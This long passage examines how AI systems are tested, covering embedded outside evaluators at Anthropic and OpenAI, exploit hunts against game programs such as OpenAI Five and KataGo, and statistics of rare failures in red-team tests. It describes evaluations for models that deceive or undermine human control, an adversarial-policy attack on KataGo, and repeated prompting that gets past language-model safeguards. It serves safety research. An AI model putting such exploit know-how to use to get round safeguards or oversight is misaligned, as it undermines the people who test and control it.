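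Anthropic moved first, announcing on 15 October that it had given six METR employees company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of its own risk assessors, as CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports. Anthropic's staff may talk to them much as they would to a colleague, except about customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. The company cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can demand redactions in narrow categories fixed beforehand, and METR may say publicly whether it thought a redaction was justified. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) gives these terms and explains that only METR has reached the highest of Anthropic's three tiers. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, still needs the company's approval to publish.

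Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons not to publish everything: some of the information could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive. Independent evaluators see this information instead of the public, and share their evidence and conclusions. The public still has to trust the evaluators, but it doesn't have to rely only on the company's word.

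OpenAI's terms, announced on 16 November, are narrower. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months checking whether models try to undermine human control over themselves or their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests, which are meant to catch behaviour such as deception. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward). Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and correct training.

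Altman had promised "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Boise State Public Radio reported the exchange in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilots but objects that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Evaluators who can't ask questions freely will have trouble checking that.

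OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo may also explain how the removals and other restrictions affect its conclusions, so readers can judge how much to trust a clean report. But Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless the company formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

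### The price of being chosen

Like the government institutes, these evaluators depend on the company's goodwill. A chosen tester who embarrasses a developer may not be invited back, while a stranger with a free account has little to lose. In October OpenAI fired three employees, two of whom believe they lost their jobs over how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says they broke its rules on sensitive information. Either way, other employees may now hesitate to talk to evaluators.

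Secrecy terms have varied widely. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post. According to Stan Ventures, OpenAI says it checks assessors' drafts only for confidential or risky material and never ties payment to favourable results. Readers can't verify this without seeing the drafts. The companies that participated in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), by contrast, had no right to approve its publication. METR called this an improvement but stressed that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability.

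Money can compromise testers too. METR accepts free use of the models but takes no payment for its evaluations. Anthropic pays Accenture, the consulting firm it named as its first embedded evaluator, and the two companies also run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* discusses this arrangement alongside an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

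Time may be the hardest constraint to overcome. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in had six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than that of human researchers. These details appear in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the details come from the investigators' own statements. Deep access can make the shortage of time worse, because it gives a handful of people far more to read.

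Legislation could reduce the dependence on developers' goodwill. According to MINT Research, Illinois will require AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits and publish summaries from January 2028. The companies will still choose their auditors. The audits will also check whether companies follow rules, which is different from trying to make a model fail.

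### What each position has to concede

Defenders of closed testing have to concede that a small team can't try everything that millions of users will do, no matter how much access it has. If they want people to trust closed tests, they also need to let the testers publish unfavorable results.

Advocates of public probing have to concede that most testing before release will be closed. Bartolo and her co-authors already accept secrecy at that stage. Advocates also can't reasonably ask for versions without safeguards on biology and hacking, so someone else will have to measure what those models could do if misused.

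Those who would open in stages favor closed testing for the most dangerous functions and public probing for most of the rest. They have to accept that early users may reveal very little and that each wider release is still somewhat risky. They should also tell the public in advance what result would stop them from opening further. Otherwise, outsiders can't tell a staged release from an ordinary launch with a short delay.

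## Game-playing systems in short matches, blind trials and open play

Games are useful for comparing ways of testing AI because everyone agrees that a program fails when it loses. A developer can arrange a short match against a champion, enter its program anonymously among ordinary players, or announce that anyone may try to beat it. Companies have tried all three since 1997. The tests differed in length, in whether opponents knew what they were playing, and in whether they could come back the next day with a better idea.

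### Matches against champions

In May 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat world champion Garry Kasparov in a six-game match, winning two games, losing one and drawing three. Kasparov asked for a rematch, but IBM declined and retired the machine, and the public never got to play it.

The match was strong evidence that a computer could compete with the best human player under tournament conditions, but poor evidence about whether Deep Blue had a weakness that someone could learn to exploit. Kasparov had not seen the machine's recent games, and IBM's engineers could adjust the program between games, so he couldn't assume that something that worked in one game would work in the next.

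In March 2016, AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, won four of five games against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Lee won the fourth game after an unusual move that AlphaGo handled badly. He may have found a type of position that the program reliably misjudged, or the position may have been a one-off. Lee lost the fifth game, which was his only remaining chance in the match to find out.

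Around the following new year, an improved version played 60 fast games online against top professionals under the name "Master" and won them all. DeepMind confirmed only afterwards that Master was AlphaGo. Sixty straight wins are much better evidence of strength than four wins out of five, but many professionals shared those games, so no single player had long to look for weaknesses.

A few games can be enough to reveal new ideas. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) argues that the real surprise of AI victories over human players was that the programs discarded established human strategies. DeepMind published many of AlphaGo's games but never released the program, so professionals could study its moves but not test it. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) describes how they discussed and learned from those moves, then changed their methods again when other Go programs became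 available. With a program of their own, they could see what it would play in any position. Searching for a weakness requires the same kind of access, which researchers later used to find one in KataGo, an open-source Go program.

DeepMind's next big project was AlphaStar, a program for StarCraft II, a video game in which players build armies and try to destroy each other's bases. According to *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019), AlphaStar beat two professionals, TLO and MaNa, by five games to nil each in private matches in December 2018. In January 2019 MaNa played one more game, live, and won by exploiting the program's failure to manage its units sensibly.

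The two men played eleven games against eleven different versions of AlphaStar, so neither could count on using in one game what he had learned in the last. MaNa's final opponent had half the training time of the versions that had beaten him, and unlike them it had to move a camera around the map to see what was happening. Korzekwa suspects that these handicaps mostly explain why this version lost, but he can't rule out that the earlier versions had the same flaw and that MaNa needed a sixth game to find it.

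OpenAI Five beat OG, the Dota 2 world champions, in a match of only two games. The blogger Irpan pointed out that OG had slipped to 11th in one ranking by then. But OpenAI Five had also beaten three other professional teams 2–0 in private, so the result probably wasn't a fluke. After the match, an interviewer asked Johan Sundstein, an OG player known as N0tail, how his team would do with more games. He was sure they would win at least one of the next five and thought that over 50 games they would start winning "very very reliably", but two games were too few to test either prediction.

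### Anonymous on the StarCraft II ladder

In July 2019 StarCraft II players in Europe could opt in to a chance of meeting DeepMind's program AlphaStar on the ladder, the game's system of ranked matches. They would not be told when they had met it. Blizzard, the game's publisher, explained in *DeepMind Research on Ladder* that the matches were blind because DeepMind wanted to know how the program performed when people "use their usual mix of strategies". Wins and losses would count towards a player's ranking as usual, and AlphaStar would not learn from the games.

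The ladder gives each player a rating that rises with wins and falls with losses, and pairs players with similar ratings. DeepMind trained a separate program for each of StarCraft II's three playable factions, Protoss, Terran and Zerg. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues report results from three points in training in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. Programs that had only learned to imitate human games played 30 games per faction and reached an average rating of 3,699, better than 84% of players. After 27 more days of training, in which versions of AlphaStar played one another, the programs played 60 games per faction on new accounts and placed in the top 0.5%. The final programs, after 44 days, played 30 games per faction, starting from the ratings the 27-day versions had earned. They finished with ratings of 6,275 for Protoss, 6,048 for Terran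 and 5,835 for Zerg, above 99.8% of ranked players.

Only 90 of the 360 games tested the final programs. AlphaStar won 61 of those 90, according to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*. A forum thread, *AlphaStar reaches GM in all three races*, breaks this down as 25 wins for Protoss and 18 each for Terran and Zerg.

Rating AlphaStar against many opponents of a similar level, none of whom had prepared for it, is a sensible way to measure its typical strength. A rating is an average by design, since it summarises results against everyone the player has met. Vinyals and colleagues state that their conditions "do not directly measure AlphaStar's susceptibility to exploitation under repeated play".

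A blind trial makes exploits harder to find. If AlphaStar always collapsed when an opponent sent a few workers to build a tower behind its base, good players still wouldn't try this against an opponent they believed to be human, because a competent human would punish it. Anyone who tried it anyway and won would assume their opponent had been careless. They couldn't arrange a second game to check, or tell their friends where to find the program. The only evidence would be one extra loss in AlphaStar's record, which would hardly change its rating.

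The secrecy was imperfect. Scientific American reports that after 50 games, some players noticed three accounts that had played exactly the same number of games over a similar period. Replays showed the accounts doing things that would be extremely hard for a person. In response, DeepMind took steps to keep the trial blind, such as switching accounts regularly.

Korzekwa describes how other players recognised their opponent only after the match. Lowko, a Dutch streamer, beat an opponent who behaved oddly near the end of the game. He later saw in the replay that the opponent had never used control groups, the keyboard shortcuts with which skilled players select their units. Other players then posted replays in which their opponents didn't use them either. In these games the suspected program trapped itself inside its base with its own buildings, crowded its units into dangerous bottlenecks,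 and stuck to tactics that weren't working.

Dave Churchill, an AI researcher at Memorial University of Newfoundland, told Scientific American that he thought AlphaStar was still vulnerable to strategies it had not seen. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) quotes MaNa as saying that, as a professional, he could "still spot some of the system's weaknesses". Both remarks look like leads for anyone who wanted an exploit, but a player who spotted a weakness could only queue for another ranked match and hope to face AlphaStar again. The trial therefore produced some evidence of weaknesses but gave people no way to find out how reliably they could be exploited.

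DeepMind had used other programs to look for exploits. In ordinary self-play, a program improves by playing copies of itself, but it can go in circles, as if switching from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. DeepMind therefore added "exploiter" programs to the training. Some played only against the current main programs, to find flaws that the main programs would then learn to correct. Vinyals and colleagues found that these exploiters did worse as training went on, and that the main programs did better against a separate set of programs that followed particular human strategies. Both results suggest that AlphaStar became harder to exploit. But the exploiters started from the same imitation of human play as the main programs, so they may well have missed strategies that a stubborn person would have tried.

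### Two months on a public ladder

*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program tested on the public ladder of Generals.io, a browser game in which two players expand across a partly hidden grid and try to capture each other's base. Between 8 April and 8 June 2026, the program played 1,147 rated games from two accounts and won 946 (82.5%). One of its accounts came first in all ten weekly standings that overlapped this period.

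It is unclear how many opponents knew they were playing a bot. The paper doesn't report that anyone told them, or describe any effort to hide it. One account was named Average Joe, which could be anyone, and the other was named L_7d_gae90_30k_ema, which looks like the label of a training run. Other bots play on the same ladder, and the site keeps a public record of every game, so regular opponents may well have worked it out.

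Those opponents could also play the program repeatedly. Mithraaaa, whom the community regards as the best player ever, had played it 256 times by 20 September, using three accounts, and had won 67 games. Another leading player, shimatetsu, had won 18 of 50. The program did not change during this time, so if either player had found a dependable exploit, its results against that player should have collapsed. There is no sign that they did, and the program won 12 of the 15 games it played against these two after the main two-month period.

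This is better evidence against a simple exploit than AlphaStar's 30 games per faction. It is still limited, because people trying to climb a ranking have a reason to avoid strange experiments that will probably lose. Straka and colleagues also used the results to estimate that an opponent would need a rating of about 132 to win half of its games, when no opponent had been above 109. That estimate assumes that a player's chances depend on the player's rating, but an exploit would let much weaker players win.

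### Beating the 2017 bot by any means

In August 2017 OpenAI took a much simpler Dota 2 program to The International, the game's main annual tournament. It played only the one-on-one version of the game, in which each player controls a single character, or hero, on one path across the map. Computer-controlled soldiers march along the path from each side, and towers defend it. A player wins by killing the opposing hero twice or destroying a tower.

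OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) lists the bot's results against professionals. On 7 August it beat two of them 3–0 and a third, Pajkatt, 2–1. On 9 August it beat Arteezy, one of the world's top players, 10–0. The next day it beat SumaiL, the leading one-on-one player, 6–0, and he called it unbeatable. On 11 August it beat Dendi, a former world champion, 2–0.

Pajkatt's single win, in closed testing, exposed a gap in the bot's training. He bought a magic wand, an item that can restore health, unusually early in the game. He then tempted the bot into a fight and used the wand and other healing items to survive it. The bot was generally very good at judging who would win a fight, but it had never faced an opponent who had a wand so early. In training, OpenAI had been choosing the bot's purchases from a list of a few dozen combinations, and it added Pajkatt's so that the bot would face it in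 self-play.

The bot that Pajkatt beat on Monday was therefore different from the one that beat Arteezy on Wednesday. SumaiL lost all six games to Thursday's version but won two of three against Wednesday's. The professionals' results are hard to combine because each of them played only a few games against a program that OpenAI was still changing.

OpenAI then let players at the tournament try to beat the bot "by any means possible". They played over 1,000 games and found three kinds of exploit that worked.

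The first involved the computer-controlled soldiers. If a player attracted the bot's soldiers as they appeared, the soldiers would chase the player's hero instead of marching to the front. By repeating this, the player could have dozens of soldiers trailing around the map while the bot's tower gradually fell. The second was to begin by buying two items that gave the player's hero a big speed advantage. This led to a quick first kill, after which the player needed only one more. The third relied mostly on skill. Some very good players killed the bot at the start of the game by hitting it with several spells in quick succession.

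The trick with the soldiers would make no sense against a person, who would see the strange procession and respond. A professional trying to win a match has little reason to experiment with it, and nothing in the professionals' defeats suggested that it would work. Not every odd idea worked. One player sent his courier, the creature that carries a hero's items, at the bot but failed to distract it.

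OpenAI thought it could repair these weaknesses in much the same way as Pajkatt's, by exposing the bot to them in training. It published no later test of whether this worked. The method also addresses only known weaknesses, one at a time. OpenAI recognised that this would not be enough for the full game, with five heroes on each side, which would require a system that could handle situations it had never seen.

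Closed testing did fairly well here. One professional found a serious weakness within three games, before the public was involved. Players in the open event then found three more kinds of weakness, but this took over 1,000 games, and OpenAI doesn't say how many of those the players won. Nobody gave a closed team the same number of games and the same instruction to win by any means.

### OpenAI Five against the internet

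In the full game of Dota 2, two teams of five play across three lanes, and each tries to destroy the Ancient, a large building in the other team's base. OpenAI Five controlled all five heroes on its team. OpenAI opened it to the public from 18 to 21 April 2019, under the name Arena, and everyone who signed up knew they would be playing against an AI.

The public could look for exploits only in a restricted version of the game. Both sides had to choose from the 17 heroes that the program could handle, and OpenAI left out items that let a player control several units at once. Earlier versions had needed more simplifications. *Leveling the Playing Field* (2019) recounts how players complained about them, and how OpenAI dropped most of them before the 2018 matches, which the program lost.

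Berner and colleagues count 3,193 teams in the 7,257 competitive games, and 29 of them won at least once. The program lost 42 games, which gives the 99.4% win rate that OpenAI announced. But 3,140 of its 7,215 wins were games that the human players abandoned. Without those games, the program won 4,075 of 4,117, or about 99.0%. GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* reports the 4,075 wins alongside the 99.4% rate, which includes the abandoned games.

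Neither rate is quite right. Many teams left because they were losing, and those games can fairly be counted as wins for the program. Others left as soon as the two sides had chosen their heroes, before the main game began, so those games tested almost nothing.

The first human win came after 459 games, a little over six hours into the event. Vice's *We Will Win*, written while Arena was still running, identifies the winners as Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand, who needed about 45 minutes. By then players were analysing the program's weaknesses together on Reddit and Discord. They learned from one winning game that the program never tried to destroy its own failing towers, which players do to deny the enemy a reward, and that it defended badly against attacks on several lanes at once. The Swedish player Niklas Högström, known as Wagamama, said he was optimistic because the humans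 were learning and the program was not.

OpenAI had fixed the program for the event, so anything that worked on Thursday should still have worked on Sunday. The professionals of 2017 never had this advantage. But shared knowledge seems to have helped only a little. When Vice published its article, the program had won 1,923 games and lost nine, one of which was under investigation. After that it lost 33 of 5,325 games, which raised its loss rate from about 0.5% to 0.6%.

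One team did far better than the rest, winning ten games in a row. According to ONE Esports, its strategy was to spread out across the lanes and refuse to fight as a group. The players killed the program's soldiers before they could reach the team's base, because buildings in Dota 2 are much tougher when attackers arrive without soldiers. They used invisibility, which the program handled poorly, to escape ambushes and attack buildings. They also bought items that do extra damage to buildings, so that once the Ancient was exposed they could destroy it before the program reacted.

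This plan suited the opponent. Berner and colleagues describe a program that relied heavily on large group battles and used them to press its advantage. It had trained mostly against its current version and otherwise against past versions, so it had probably met few opponents who avoided those battles for a whole game. OpenAI's staff had also written fixed rules for a few of its decisions, such as the order in which it bought items. Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, called these rules a clear weakness that more training would not change, but said the program could learn to deal with invisibility.

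Winning still took a lot of skill. GamesBeat reports that the 115 players who beat the program had an average rating of 6,500, and OpenAI's announcement put a rating of 5,000 at about the 95th percentile. Before the event, Irpan had predicted that somebody would find a trick the program couldn't handle, and that the number of people trying would matter more than their ability. Somebody did find a winning approach, but it was a demanding strategy that suited strong players, unlike the 2017 trick with the soldiers. Brockman concluded that nobody had found the kind of easy exploit that works on hand-programmed bots.

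That conclusion is reasonable for a test of this length, though the test was less thorough than the headline numbers suggest. Arena had 39,356 participants, but they also played 34,466 cooperative games, in which people and the program were on the same side. The teams that competed against the program played little more than two games each on average, so most of them can't have searched seriously for a weakness.

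### Did people learn to beat it reliably?

Chollet's claim that players could reliably beat OpenAI Five within days is wrong for the public at large. More than 99% of the teams never won a game. OpenAI Five lost 42 games, ten of them to the team with the ten-game streak. The other 28 winning teams shared the remaining 32 wins, so at least 24 of them won exactly once and never showed that they could do it again.

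Chollet's claim fits one team, which used the same strategy to win ten games in a row against a program that otherwise lost about one in 100. That is very unlikely to be luck, and one such case is enough to support his point about worst-case performance. But his wording wrongly suggests that the public had learned how to beat the program. By the end of a long weekend, one skilled group had done so and nearly everyone else was still losing.

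OpenAI retired the program, so nobody found out whether, with more time, the strategy would have spread or Sundstein's team would have had its 50 games. In May and June 2019 OpenAI trained a new version from scratch, and Berner and colleagues report that it won over 98% of its games against OpenAI Five. This large gain in strength doesn't show whether the new version would also have lost to opponents who refused to fight. OpenAI could have checked this without another public event by inviting the ten-win team back.

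## How many attempts it takes to find a rare weakness

OG lost both of its games against OpenAI Five. Two games could hardly expose a weakness that makes the program lose one game in a hundred, but thousands might. The number needed depends on how often the program fails and whether players learn from one game to the next.

### What a clean record rules out

Let *p* be the chance that a system fails on a single attempt. Assume for now that *p* never changes and that no attempt affects another. The system survives one attempt with probability 1 − *p* and *n* attempts with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one failure in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If the system fails once in a hundred attempts on average, the chance of seeing a failure is 2% in two attempts, 63% in 100 and 95% in 300.

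The formula also shows how large *p* could plausibly be after *n* attempts without a failure. The 95% upper bound is the largest *p* at which such a run would still have a 5% chance of happening. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n* for large *n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

Two wins in two games are compatible with a failure rate of up to 78%, so the match against OG alone doesn't rule out that OG would normally beat the program three times out of four. The upper bound falls to 39% with six wins in six, the 2017 bot's record against SumaiL, and to about 5% with AlphaGo's 60 straight wins online. It would fall to 0.3% with a thousand straight wins.

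Safety tests on language models have the same problem. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers a model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000. A standard test of 313 prompts has a 73% chance of finding no harmful answers. Getting that chance below 5% takes about 3,000 prompts, but the largest of the eight test sets in the paper has 2,100. The paper suggests that companies publish the upper bound on the rate of harmful answers alongside a clean result, which would require no extra testing.

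Even 3,000 prompts are few compared with actual use. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that deployed models answer billions of queries a day. A model that failed once in a million queries would pass nearly any of these tests and still fail about a thousand times in every billion queries.

### The average rate in the Arena

OpenAI Five's 42 losses in 7,257 public games give a *p* of about 0.0058, or one loss in 173 games. At that rate, there was a 93% chance of a loss within the first 459 games, but the first human win came only after that. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* reports that only three teams had beaten it after 1,000 games, when the average rate predicts about six losses. Chance could easily account for these gaps, so a constant *p* fits the event as a whole reasonably well.

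It doesn't fit the team that won ten games in a row. If every game had the same chance of a human win, the probability of ten straight wins would be 0.0058 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 4 in 10²³. Allowing for the thousands of games at which such a streak could have started makes almost no difference. Even three wins in a row should turn up in no more than one Arena in 700, yet WIN.gg mentions a second team that managed a streak of at least three. (Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) counts three such teams besides the ten-win team, but the totals that Berner and colleagues give leave room for two at most.)

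The upper bound can also be applied to the team, whose ten wins without a loss suggest that it would lose at most 26% of its games against the program. That figure is a little less precise than it looks, since people noticed the team only because of its streak. But the program, which lost 0.6% of its games overall, was losing most of its games against these five people.

Ordinary professional skill is a poor explanation for their ten wins in a row. The program had won eight straight games against professional teams, counting OG and the three private matches. If it was equally strong in all eight, that record puts the professionals' chance of winning a game at no more than 31%. A strategy that the program couldn't handle is a much better explanation.

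### People learn and share

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but players learn from earlier games. At the Arena's average rate, a team that played 50 games would have a 25% chance of winning at least one. OG's Johan Sundstein expected his team to be winning reliably by then because he assumed that his players would learn. The Arena made learning easier because the program stayed the same throughout.

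Teams that won at least once also seem to have played more games. GamesBeat reports a 24% win rate for these teams. If that is their combined rate, they played about 175 games, or about six each, while the other teams averaged just over two. Persistence may have helped them win, but winning may also have encouraged them to keep playing. The 24% rate is not by itself evidence of skill, because it excludes teams that never won. A team that won one of its six games by luck would have a 17% win rate.

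An average rate can't show whether a repeatable exploit exists. Imagine two programs that each lose 42 of 7,257 games. One makes an occasional random blunder. The other loses every time an opponent tries a certain opening, which happened in only 42 games. Once someone posts that opening online, anybody can beat the second program.

A language model can give different answers to the same input, so a single attempt can miss a weakness. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five small open models without jailbreaks. With one attempt per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them. With 10,000 attempts per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, went from 0.3% to 17.9%.

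Another program judged the answers. If it wrongly flagged just one safe answer in 10,000, it would raise a false alarm on most requests when each was repeated 10,000 times. Olmo's low figure suggests that the judge was more accurate than that, at least on Olmo's answers. So a persistent user may sometimes get past a safeguard just by repeating a request, although doing so thousands of times is very inefficient.

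If each input has its own chance *pᵢ* of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure across *n* inputs is 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ). Jones and colleagues found that a few inputs often account for most of the risk. They estimated how likely each input was to cause a failure, including inputs that rarely did, and used the ten riskiest to predict the risk from the worst input in a much larger set. Their forecasts from 900 inputs to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of cases involving misuse.

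This method makes a small test more informative, but it assumes that later inputs will resemble the ones in the test. Jones and colleagues studied attackers who don't adapt. A forecast based on OpenAI Five's ordinary games would probably have missed how vulnerable it was to a team that refused to fight.

### Why variety can matter more than volume

Suppose a chatbot has a weakness that appears only in a language spoken by one tester in 100. Testers who speak it trigger the weakness on half of their attempts, and other testers never do, so the average failure rate is 0.5%. If 1,000 randomly chosen testers make one attempt each, they have a 99% chance of finding the weakness. If ten testers make 100 attempts each, the total is also 1,000 attempts, but their chance is under 10% because most groups of ten include no one who speaks the language.

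Angell and colleagues report that rewording a request, without trying to get around the safeguards, can change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Ten people who phrase a question differently may therefore explore more of a system's behavior than one person who asks it a thousand times in the same words.

The best evidence on real testers comes from ordinary software. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart et al., 2016) starts from Raymond's claim about eyeballs and examines 35 bug bounty programmes on HackerOne. The number of bugs found grew roughly as the number of researchers to the power of 1.10, so twice as many researchers found about 2.1 times as many bugs. But each researcher's chance of finding another bug in the same programme fell quickly. The study advises organisers to keep bringing in new people.

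These findings favour recruiting newcomers over paying the same people to continue. But the 1.10 figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Programmes with many easy bugs or generous rewards attract more researchers, so some of the extra bugs may be a cause of the larger crowd rather than a result of it. Maillart and colleagues also studied bounty hunters, who can move to a new target when the easy bugs run out. A salaried tester with deeper access might keep finding bugs for longer.

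Some newcomers also contribute more than others. Trail of Bits' *On Bounties and Boffins* (2019) draws on a study of the market for software bugs in which a few hunters reported the most bugs, and the best ones, and earned most of the money. An organiser who knew in advance who those hunters were could hire them instead of inviting the public.

### Estimating what remains unfound

A developer can learn something about undiscovered weaknesses from how often testers rediscover known ones. If every new report describes a known problem, the testers have probably found most of what they can find. If many reports describe new problems, a lot of weaknesses probably remain undiscovered.

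The Good–Turing method estimates the chance that the next failure testers find will be of a new kind. It divides the number of kinds of failure they have seen exactly once by the total number of failures they have seen. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed the method during the Second World War while breaking Germany's Enigma ciphers.

Suppose, in another invented example, that testers make 1,000 attempts and record 20 failures. One trick accounts for eight of them, a second for five and a third for three. The other four are each of a different kind. Because four kinds have appeared only once, the estimated chance that the next failure will be of a new kind is 4/20, or 20%. Dividing by attempts instead of failures gives 4/1,000, the estimated chance that the next *attempt* will reveal a new kind. *STADS* (2018), which applies the method to automated software testing, uses the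 inverse of this second figure as the expected wait, which here would be 250 more attempts.

The estimate depends on what counts as a kind of failure. If the developer counts eight uses of one trick as eight kinds because the wording varied, the number of kinds seen only once rises sharply. For this reason, *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), which uses Good–Turing reasoning to measure how well a system's data cover the conditions it will meet, treats the choice of categories as a key step.

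*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes an error margin that holds at one moment chosen in advance from one that holds throughout a test. A developer who checks the estimate every day and stops when it looks good needs the second kind, which is wider.

People in public contests copy each other. If one person posts a trick and 50 others use it, many of the failures fall into a single category and the search looks more complete than it is. It would help if organisers counted each trick once for every person who found it independently, if they can tell who did.

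Even a careful estimate applies only to further attempts of the same kind by the same kind of people. In the rare-language example, ten testers who don't speak the language could keep testing until they found only failures they had already seen. Their estimate would then fall towards zero even though the weakness remained.

### More testers, longer tests or different testers

When a fault occurs at random in ordinary use, the number of attempts matters much more than who makes them. Software can often make those attempts more cheaply than people can. Inviting more people makes more sense when the developer does not know what sort of person would find the remaining weaknesses.

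Longer tests are better for finding weaknesses that take practice to exploit. Players in the Arena spent two and a half hours on average, according to GamesBeat, and one spent nearly 30 hours. A single game can last 45 minutes, so two and a half hours is barely enough to form a theory and try it out. A developer that wants people to learn has to let them return to an unchanged version of the system, and should probably let them compare notes, even though this makes the statistics unreliable.

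When the same testers keep reporting the same failures, the developer should look for different people before paying for more hours. Comparing the findings of two groups that worked separately gives a rough estimate of how many weaknesses remain. If a closed team finds 40 weaknesses and the public finds 50, with 38 in common, the estimated total is 40 × 50 / 38, or about 53. Together they have found 52, so few seem to remain. But this assumes the groups searched independently. If both tend to miss the same weaknesses, the estimate will be too low, so the second group should differ from the first as much as possible.

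Whichever it chooses, a developer should ask people who succeed to do it again. OpenAI could have invited each of the Arena's 29 winning teams to play ten more games, which would have added at most 290 games, or 4% of the total. A team with only the average chance would have had a 6% chance of winning at least one. A strong team might have won two or three by playing well, and a team with an exploit would have won most of them.

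## Go programs beaten by a specially trained opponent

The Go program KataGo has had far more public exposure than OpenAI Five got in its long weekend. Its creator, David Wu, published it in 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals have since played against it or used it to analyse their games. Anyone can download the program and the versions Wu saved during its training. If ordinary use by many people reliably revealed serious weaknesses, somebody should have found KataGo's.

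A small research team found the most serious known weakness in the Go program KataGo by training another program to beat it. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that plays Go badly but won more than 95% of its games against KataGo at a setting far above human level. As far as the team knew, nobody had exploited the weakness before.

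### What players had noticed

The weakness concerns groups of stones that form a closed loop. Wu suggested to the team that programs like KataGo struggle to judge such groups, which are normally very rare. Wang and colleagues don't say whether he or anyone else had noticed this before the attack. Somebody may well have seen KataGo misjudge a loop and thought little of it, since a single misjudgment doesn't show how to win. People did know of other weaknesses in Go programs, and KataGo had built-in protection against some of them.

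Players on KGS, a Go server, had the opportunity to find an exploit, because they could play a KataGo bot as often as they liked and adjust their strategy while the bot stayed the same. But most people used KataGo to get better at Go, and someone who wants to improve has little reason to play bad moves on purpose. Nobody had announced a contest or a prize either. The case shows that a serious weakness can go unnoticed through years of ordinary use, but it is weaker evidence about what a crowd trying to break the program would have found.

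### How the attacker learned

The researchers limited themselves to gray-box access to KataGo's neural network, although its weights were public. They kept KataGo frozen, so it could not learn from its defeats.

For each position, KataGo's network produces a probability for every possible move and an estimate of who will win. KataGo searches ahead by trying sequences of moves, and each search step adds one position to the tree of possibilities. From games KataGo played against itself, the network learned to predict the moves the search favored and the eventual winner.

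The attacker used similar methods, but it played its training games against the frozen KataGo and learned only from its own turns. Learning from KataGo's turns as well would have taught it to imitate KataGo. It also started with a random network, which left it free to find odd strategies.

Its search was different too. When an ordinary Go program looks ahead, it uses its own network to predict both players' moves. That makes sense in self-play, but a program hunting for KataGo's mistakes needs to predict what KataGo will do. At its own turns, the attacker explored whichever move *c* had the highest value of

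*V*(*c*) + *α* · *P*(*c*) · √(*N* − 1) / (1 + *n*(*c*)).

Here *V*(*c*) is the average estimated result after move *c*, *P*(*c*) is the probability that the attacker's network gives *c*, *N* measures how much the search has explored from the current position, *n*(*c*) measures how much of that exploration followed *c*, and *α* is a constant. The *V*(*c*) term favours moves that have looked good so far, while the rest of the formula favours promising moves that the search has hardly tried. On KataGo's turns, the attacker ran KataGo's own network and drew a move from the probabilities it produced. The search could therefore find plans that worked against KataGo even if any sensible opponent would have refuted them.

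This method treats KataGo as if it never looked ahead. The team also tried running KataGo's full search at each of KataGo's simulated turns. This predicted its moves better but required far too much computation when KataGo searched deeply.

An attacker that started out playing randomly would lose every game to full-strength KataGo and have trouble improving. The researchers therefore trained it against an early, weak version first and moved to a later one whenever the attacker won more than half its games. Once the attacker could beat the latest version playing without search, they gradually increased KataGo's search, up to 131,072 steps per move.

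### From early passing to encircled groups

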